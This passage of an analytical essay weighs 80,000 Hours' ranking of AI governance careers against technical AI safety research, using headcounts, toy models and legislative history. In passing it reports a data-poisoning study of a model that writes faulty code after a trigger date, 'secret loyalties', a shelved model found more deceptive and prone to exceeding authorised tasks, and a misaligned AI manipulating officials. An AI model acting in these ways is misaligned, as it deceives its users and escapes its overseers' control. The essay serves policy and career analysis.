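According to the review, there are far more such roles than people qualified to fill them, and even a bachelor's degree in computer science is often highly valued in Washington. Tom Milton, who runs a British hardware lab, estimated on the 80,000 Hours podcast that only about 50 engineers worldwide work on verifying how AI chips are being used. A treaty to slow AI development would probably require such verification. The main drawback for the engineer is that frontier AI companies pay much more, and the gap widens with seniority.

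80,000 Hours kept adding reviews after June, including one on AI safety in national security, but its new releases up to 25 November 2026 include no new ranking of careers.

### From one AI problem to several

The ranking of problems has changed less than the order of the two careers. 80,000 Hours has had AI at the top since 2016. At that time it scored problems on a scale where two points meant a tenfold difference in how promising they were to work on. It rated AI risk over a thousand times more promising than health in developing countries, its lowest-rated area (Effective Altruism Concepts, *80,000 Hours focus area recommendations*).

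In the 2017 profile, Wiblin gave AI 15 out of 16 for scale, 8 out of 12 for neglectedness and 4 out of 8 for solvability. Behind these scores were three estimates:

- a 1–10% chance of a serious catastrophe caused by machine intelligence within 100 years
- about $10 million a year of funding
- a reduction of around 1% in the existing risk if effort doubled

Taken literally, the estimates imply that another $10 million a year would have lowered the chance of catastrophe by 0.01 to 0.1 percentage points. That would be a remarkably cheap way to reduce the risk of a disaster on this scale. But the result is directly proportional to the solvability estimate, which is mostly guesswork.

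Benjamin Hilton wrote a much longer profile for 80,000 Hours in 2022. He put the risk of an existential catastrophe from AI (human extinction or an equally permanent loss of power) within 100 years at around 10%, but was open to figures as low as 0.5% or well above 50%. Spending on reducing the worst risks had reached about $50 million in 2020. Hilton counted around 300 people working directly on the problem, about two-thirds of them in technical research and the rest in strategy, policy and advocacy.

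Hilton counted roughly 200 technical people and 100 others, in the same year that 80,000 Hours moved technical research to the top. By headcount alone, policy was the more neglected of the two, but the ranking also depended on where employers needed people, which can favor the less neglected field. Hilton's count was very rough, with a 90% confidence interval from about 100 to 1,500 people.

Up to this point, 80,000 Hours had treated AI mainly as one problem, and its profile of that problem was mostly about AI systems whose goals conflict with human interests. Two changes followed in 2025.

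In April, 80,000 Hours decided to focus its proactive effort on helping the arrival of artificial general intelligence go well. It thought such systems were plausible by 2030, much sooner than most of its staff would have predicted five years earlier. It also saw a chance to influence them before laws and norms were in place. It would keep its older articles online and still list jobs outside AI, though more selectively, but would do little or no research into careers unrelated to AI.

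This changed 80,000 Hours' work more than its ranking of problems. One commenter was saddened by the decision and would have preferred a separate organisation for AI, arguing that newer, smaller projects couldn't quickly replace a trusted source of advice on many causes. 80,000 Hours replied that it had considered a separate website and might still create one, but that its existing site didn't reflect how urgent it thought AI was.

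In June, 80,000 Hours' *Updates to our list of the world's most pressing problems* (2025) added AI-enabled power grabs near the top of the list. In such a power grab, a small group uses AI to take and keep extraordinary power. An earlier profile on stable totalitarianism had covered a similar risk, but only as an emerging challenge. 80,000 Hours thought the new problem might deserve extra people even more than AI takeover, given how few worked on it. The update also gave more prominence to several speculative problems, including the moral status of digital minds and gradual disempowerment, in which competition pushes people to hand over control to AI bit by bit.

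Small Wars Journal's *What Are the Most Pressing World Problems?* (January 2026) reproduced the list. Power-seeking AI systems came first, extreme power concentration second and engineered pandemics third. A group of "emerging challenges", most of them consequences of AI, came fourth, ahead of great power conflict, factory farming and global health.

By May, Todd was calling the top three problems "nearly tied" in *A 15-year search for the world's most pressing problem* (2026). In its strategy statement published that month, 80,000 Hours named power-seeking AI, extreme concentration of power and AI-enabled biological risks as examples of the issues it focuses on, and called such issues the most pressing "by a considerable margin".

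In the March 2026 version of the list, 80,000 Hours wrote that it was "pretty sure" the exact order was wrong in some ways. It also listed its most important assumptions, including that advanced AI could arrive very soon and transform the world, and that future generations matter. Without those assumptions, AI would stand out less, and global health might come first for someone who also gave no moral weight to animals.

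### What the split does for governance

If the problem is an AI system that pursues the wrong goals, the obvious remedy is to build a better one, and policy mainly helps by getting people to use it. Concentration of power is different because an AI system that reliably obeys its owner could make it worse. Todd points out that dictators today need the loyalty of many people in the military, whereas one person could in theory command a military run by AI. He also notes that a company or country's six-month lead might suddenly become equivalent to a six-year one if AI began to speed up its own development.

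Gradual disempowerment could also happen even if every system works as its users intend. Todd's example is a country that keeps humans in charge of military decisions and loses to one that doesn't. No single country can solve that by improving its own software, and Todd knows of no convincing proposal to prevent it. On digital minds, he thinks people need to find a middle course between treating AIs as tools and giving them rights that might let them dominate by sheer numbers. Legislators and courts would have to make that decision, though technical research could inform it.

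A made-up example shows why this matters for careers. Suppose 60% of the danger from AI comes from misalignment and 40% from human power grabs. A technical advance that halves the risk of misalignment removes 30% of the total danger, while a set of rules that cuts both risks by a third removes about 33%. If misalignment were the whole danger, the technical advance would remove 50% of it and the rules about 33%.

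The number of people working on each problem also supports this. Todd estimates that about 1,000 people research AI alignment and control, and that only tens work directly on preventing AI-enabled concentration of power. 80,000 Hours makes the same comparison in its career guide. It probably overstates the difference somewhat, because the second problem is defined so narrowly. Many people who work on antitrust law, military oversight or election security do relevant work but aren't counted.

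The new work also includes jobs for technical researchers, such as finding hidden behaviour in AI systems. 80,000 Hours worries about "secret loyalties", where a system appears to serve the public but its makers have trained it to serve their own interests. Todd cites research in which tampered training data produced a model that wrote secure code until a certain date and faulty code afterwards.

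The made-up example also assumes that the same rules would reduce both risks, and they might not. In a debate on the 80,000 Hours podcast in 2026, Katja Grace of AI Impacts argued that a takeover by AI was both more likely and worse than a power grab by humans, while Tom Davidson of the research group Forethought thought the two risks were comparable. They agreed on slowing AI development, but Davidson warned that a badly designed pause could let a president block most new models and approve the one that was helpful only to the president. Grace added that a misaligned AI might manipulate an official with that much power. Davidson would rather make deployment depend on outside auditors whom the president can't fire, and those auditors would need to know how to test a model.

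## Do the reasons for ranking one career above the other hold up?

Most of the reasons 80,000 Hours gave in 2024 for ranking governance first amount to four claims: governance is less developed, it has more openings than before, technical solutions need good policy to have any effect, and governments have become more willing to act. The first claim was strong when hardly anyone worked on governance, but it's now fairly weak. The second is true but of little use to an applicant. The third depends on probabilities that nobody knows, and the fourth has held up much better for US states than for Congress.

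### Which field has fewer people?

In a simple model of diminishing returns, a field with *n* workers produces total value *k* ln *n*, where *k* reflects how much the work matters and how easy progress is. Each doubling of the workforce adds the same amount, so going from 100 workers to 200 is worth as much as going from 1,000 to 2,000. One more worker adds about *k*/*n* (the derivative of *k* ln *n*). If two fields have the same *k*, an extra worker adds more value in the smaller one.

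In its 2021 review, *Long-term AI policy strategy research and implementation*, 80,000 Hours repeated Brundage's claim that the two kinds of work were equally important, which is roughly the same as assuming that *k* is equal for both. It estimated that the technical field had perhaps 20–50 full-time researchers and said there were "only a handful" of people working on strategy or long-term policy. If a handful is five, one more person in strategy or policy adds *k*/5, while one more technical researcher adds between *k*/50 and *k*/20.

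The table shows the same calculation with later figures. The last two rows come from a count of staff at AI safety organisations, first made in 2022 and updated in 2025.

| Estimate | Technical | Non-technical | Value of one more non-technical worker, relative to one more technical worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80,000 Hours, 2021 | 20–50 | about 5 | 4–10 times |
| Hilton, 2022 | about 200 | about 100 | 2 times |
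| Staff count, 2022 | about 300 | about 100 | 3 times |
| Staff count, 2025 | about 600 | about 500 | 1.2 times |

The 2021 figures were probably out of date when 80,000 Hours published them. Even the low end of Hilton's range for 2022, 100 people in total, would include about 67 technical workers if two-thirds were technical. According to the 2025 count, technical staff grew by about 21% a year, and at that rate growing from 50 people to 200 would take over seven years. In its 2026 review of fieldbuilding, 80,000 Hours says only a few dozen people worked full time on AI risk in 2017, so 20–50 looks more like a figure from around then.

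To rank above policy, technical research would have needed a *k* at least four times as large on the 2021 figures, but it needs one just over 20% larger on the 2025 figures. Nobody can estimate *k* precisely enough to detect a 20% difference, so headcounts no longer show which career ranks higher.

They also depend on which jobs count. Hilton left out people still training for the field and people who help indirectly, including himself. The 2025 count misses many academics who do safety work outside dedicated organisations. It also includes 25 non-technical staff at a Cambridge research centre where one employee thought maybe a quarter did work relevant to transformative AI. If only half of the 500 non-technical workers were working on risks from advanced AI, the ratio would double to 2.4.

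The answer depends even more on where someone draws the boundaries of each field. Michael Dickens, who reviewed the field for the research organisation Rethink Priorities, cites an estimate from LinkedIn data that governance has three researchers for every advocate. If that ratio held for all 500 people in governance, about 125 would be advocates, and one more would be worth nearly five times as much as one more technical researcher. Dividing up technical research as well reverses the result. The 2025 count lists only 11 people at organisations it classes under AI control, which means keeping AI systems safe to use even if they are misaligned. By the same arithmetic, one more person there would be worth over ten times as much as one more advocate.

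### Can either field take more people?

The number of governance jobs had risen a lot by 2024, but the number of jobs per qualified candidate matters more to an applicant. In 2021, the two fields seemed to have different problems. *AI Safety researcher career review* (Todd, 2021) said technical research had plenty of funding but too few people able to use it. On the policy side, 80,000 Hours thought strategy research had until recently been very hard to enter for anyone who couldn't quickly become one of the top 30 or so people in the field. It guessed that policy positions "could absorb hundreds of people".

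By late 2025, the shortage of managers was a major constraint on technical research. MATS Research, which runs a fellowship for new safety researchers, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders, and found that employers were choosing candidates who needed little supervision. A candidate's best evidence was past work with the employer or with someone the employer trusted, which counted for more than credentials or publications.

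Training programmes have increased the number of people seeking technical safety jobs. 80,000 Hours cites an estimate that about 2,000 AI safety research fellows will train in 2026, compared with around 300 in other kinds of work. If the technical field had 600 people and kept growing by 21% a year, it would add about 126 jobs, or one for every 16 research fellows. The real odds are better, because people leave jobs, some fellows study policy and the headcount is incomplete. But even with three times as many jobs, most fellows would not get one. The website *AIS Hiring Snapshot* found that only 6% of advertised openings at eight safety organisations were accessible to people early in their careers, while 46% had explicitly senior titles.

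Governance is also hard to enter. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a US think tank, received thousands of applications for one round of a policy fellowship, but heard from only a few qualified people when it tried to hire someone to help run the fellowship. MATS Research found that many technically strong candidates for governance jobs didn't know which agencies exist or how Congress differs from the executive branch. Employers wanted direct experience of government, which people can't get from reading. MATS Research did fewer interviews on governance than on technical work, so its evidence on governance is weaker, but it fits what 80,000 Hours says about government careers.

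Both fields seem to have much more room for experienced people than for beginners. Technical research lacks people who can choose good projects and manage others, and governance lacks people who understand both AI and government. In May 2026, Todd told Zershaaneh Qureshi on the 80,000 Hours podcast that many organisations named operations as a bottleneck, and he described communications as another. He said there was still a huge need for people in policy and government, and that more technical researchers would be great too.

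For a beginner, the value of taking a job depends on who would have got it otherwise. 80,000 Hours says there's often a big gap between the best candidate and the second best. That's a good reason for exceptional applicants to choose the field where they stand out, but an average applicant may just displace a similar person in either field.

Automation by AI may somewhat favour governance careers. Organisations told MATS Research that within two to five years they expected to need fewer junior staff to carry out technical work, and more people with research judgement or interpersonal skills. Senior engineers also got more out of AI coding tools, because they noticed when the code was badly designed. AI can draft policy memos too, but a staffer's relationships with people in other congressional offices are harder to automate.

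### Does technical work need policy to succeed?

Suppose a good outcome requires both a technical solution to misalignment and its adoption by every important developer. As invented numbers, let the chance of a solution be 0.6 and the chance of adoption, if a solution exists, be 0.3. The chance of a good outcome is then 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18. Adding 0.01 to the chance of a solution raises the chance of a good outcome by 0.01 × 0.3 = 0.003, while adding 0.01 to the chance of adoption raises it by 0.6 × 0.01 = 0.006. An extra percentage point therefore helps more when it goes to the less likely condition.

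Policy's advantage here depends on the numbers chosen. With a 0.3 chance of a solution and a 0.6 chance of adoption, technical work comes out ahead by the same margin. It also comes out ahead with the original numbers if a year of someone's technical work raises the chance of a solution by more than twice as much as a year of their policy work would raise the chance of adoption. And the two chances probably aren't independent, given Brundage's point about safety methods that barely reduce performance. If a technical advance adds 0.01 to both chances, the outcome improves by 0.0091, which is more than the gain from policy above. Policy that gives researchers more time could also raise both chances.

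The best argument for technical work is that regulators can't require a method nobody has invented. Dickens thinks the field is "nowhere close" to solving alignment. In the model, a lower chance of a solution makes each percentage point of adoption worth less, but it doesn't change the value of each percentage point that technical work adds to the chance of a solution. Dickens still prefers policy, because alignment looks very hard to make progress on and it's less clear how hard it would be to get good regulation. He also favours a moratorium on frontier AI development, which the model leaves out. If governments could stop development for long enough, a good outcome wouldn't need a technical solution any time soon.

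A recent decision at OpenAI drew on both kinds of work. In September 2026, Reuters reported that the company had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that it was more deceptive and had trouble staying within authorised tasks. OpenAI might not have known about these problems without good tests, and managers could more easily have ignored the results if there had been no standard for release.

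But this was OpenAI's own standard, and the company could weaken it under competitive pressure. Dickens notes that companies have edited their safety policies when they failed to meet them, and he would make published policies legally binding. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, so keeping to the standard doesn't seem to have delayed it much, and a rule that held a company back for a year would be a harder test of its willingness to comply.

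### Were governments ready to act?

In the week of 80,000 Hours' August 2024 announcement, California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill requiring developers of the most expensive AI models to guard against catastrophic harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later. In January 2025, President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI.

Dickens read the veto of SB 1047 as a near-win, which suggested that a win wasn't far away. At the state level, that was about right. In 2025 California passed SB 53, a milder law that requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. New York and Illinois have since passed frontier safety legislation too. 80,000 Hours credits SB 1047 with starting a wide public debate and probably giving many policymakers their first exposure to the main issues, so work on a failed bill wasn't necessarily wasted.

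Congress has been slower. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* reports that the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan released a draft of the Great American AI Act in June 2026, shortly after a White House order on AI security. The draft would override state laws on AI development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The Institute for Law & AI called it the best attempt so far at a federal framework for frontier AI but said Congress shouldn't pass it as written. The institute wanted the bill to override fewer state laws and give the federal government somewhat stronger powers.

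In July, Obernolte introduced the narrower FRONTIER Act, which would require independent audits, incident reports and assessments of catastrophic risk, with rules that vary by developer size (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). Senate negotiators went further in September with a draft that would let the government block unsafe models (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). But none of the 11 AI bills that cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026).

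Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January 2027. *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Klaassen, Klonick and Smith, 2026) expects the patchwork of state AI laws to survive but considers a federal standard possible.

80,000 Hours was right that politicians would pay much more attention to AI, but two years later that attention had produced only state laws and draft federal bills. It is still a decent argument for governance careers, because expert staff can have a lot of influence while a bill is in draft, for example over how many state laws it overrides, and they can help stop a bad bill. But it is a poor basis for a long-term ranking, because a career lasts decades and one election can change the political outlook.

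The industry's position has also changed since 2024. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, to ask the US government to support an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown in September, and Axios reported that Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk had backed the call. In November, Amodei proposed mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, government power to block risky training, and a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before companies use a much stronger model to help build the next one. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture".

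These calls make regulation look more feasible, but industry opposition continues. Leading the Future, a network of political committees backed by venture capitalists and AI executives, has reported raising more than $75 million, according to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*. Amodei's plan would also create a lot of technical work. Somebody would have to do the outside testing, and a 60-day wait is only useful if researchers can find and fix serious problems in that time.

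### Criticism of the ranking

Dickens thinks public and political advocacy deserves more people than either technical or policy research. He argues that research reduces risk only if governments and companies act on it, and that few people are drafting laws or trying to persuade politicians to pass them. Policy research is also slow to have an effect, he says, and it may be too late by the time researchers agree on how to govern AI. He acknowledges that he spent only three months on the review, has no background in policy and made no serious attempt to measure how much work goes into each area.

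The usual objection is that advocacy can backfire. Dickens replies that peaceful protests increased public support in the research he reviewed, so milder advocacy probably helps too, though he has no direct evidence that it does. He accepts that some past advocacy backfired because talk of AI's importance encouraged people to build it, and he recommends emphasising the danger.

Transformer, a publication about AI, argues for a broad popular movement that also takes up jobs, surveillance and child safety. The commentator Anton Leicht objects that such a movement might drop existential risk and damage the field's reputation for expertise. Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First answers that Congress will deal with AI anyway, and that whichever groups organise will shape the result. They could both be right, because existential risk came last among the public's worries about AI in a 2025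 poll that Transformer cites. A popular movement might well get Congress to act, but on other issues. 80,000 Hours has moved some way towards the advocates, since its 2026 list includes AI safety advocacy and tags US electoral politics as a "key bottleneck".

Other critics think technical research still needs people most. *(Even) More Early-Career EAs Should Try AI Safety Technical Research* called it "extremely neglected", with only 100–200 people doing it full time. The author later added a note that governance now seemed more tractable than before and alignment less so, which changes their estimate of *k* in the earlier model. Todd partly supports the technical side. He told Qureshi that misalignment and loss of control were probably still the most important and neglected risks, but also that the other risks need many people without technical skills. That second point is the main reply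 to anyone who treats AI safety as a single engineering problem.

80,000 Hours' independence is also in question. Its main funder, Coefficient Giving, also funds MATS Research. In its 2024 update, 80,000 Hours sent readers to its funder's list of desired governance candidates, and its fieldbuilding review relies partly on the funder's survey of people in the field. If the same organisation funds the career advisers, the trainers and some of the employers, their agreement about which skills are scarce is weaker evidence than it appears.

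It's less clear that this biases the order of the two careers. Dickens says philanthropists spend more on technical research than on policy, so a ranking based only on funding would probably have kept technical research first in 2024. The bigger risk is that everyone involved shares the same blind spots. 80,000 Hours discloses who funds it, so readers can account for that, but they would still need to ask someone outside that network, such as a congressional staffer or an academic with other funding, whether the advice seems right.
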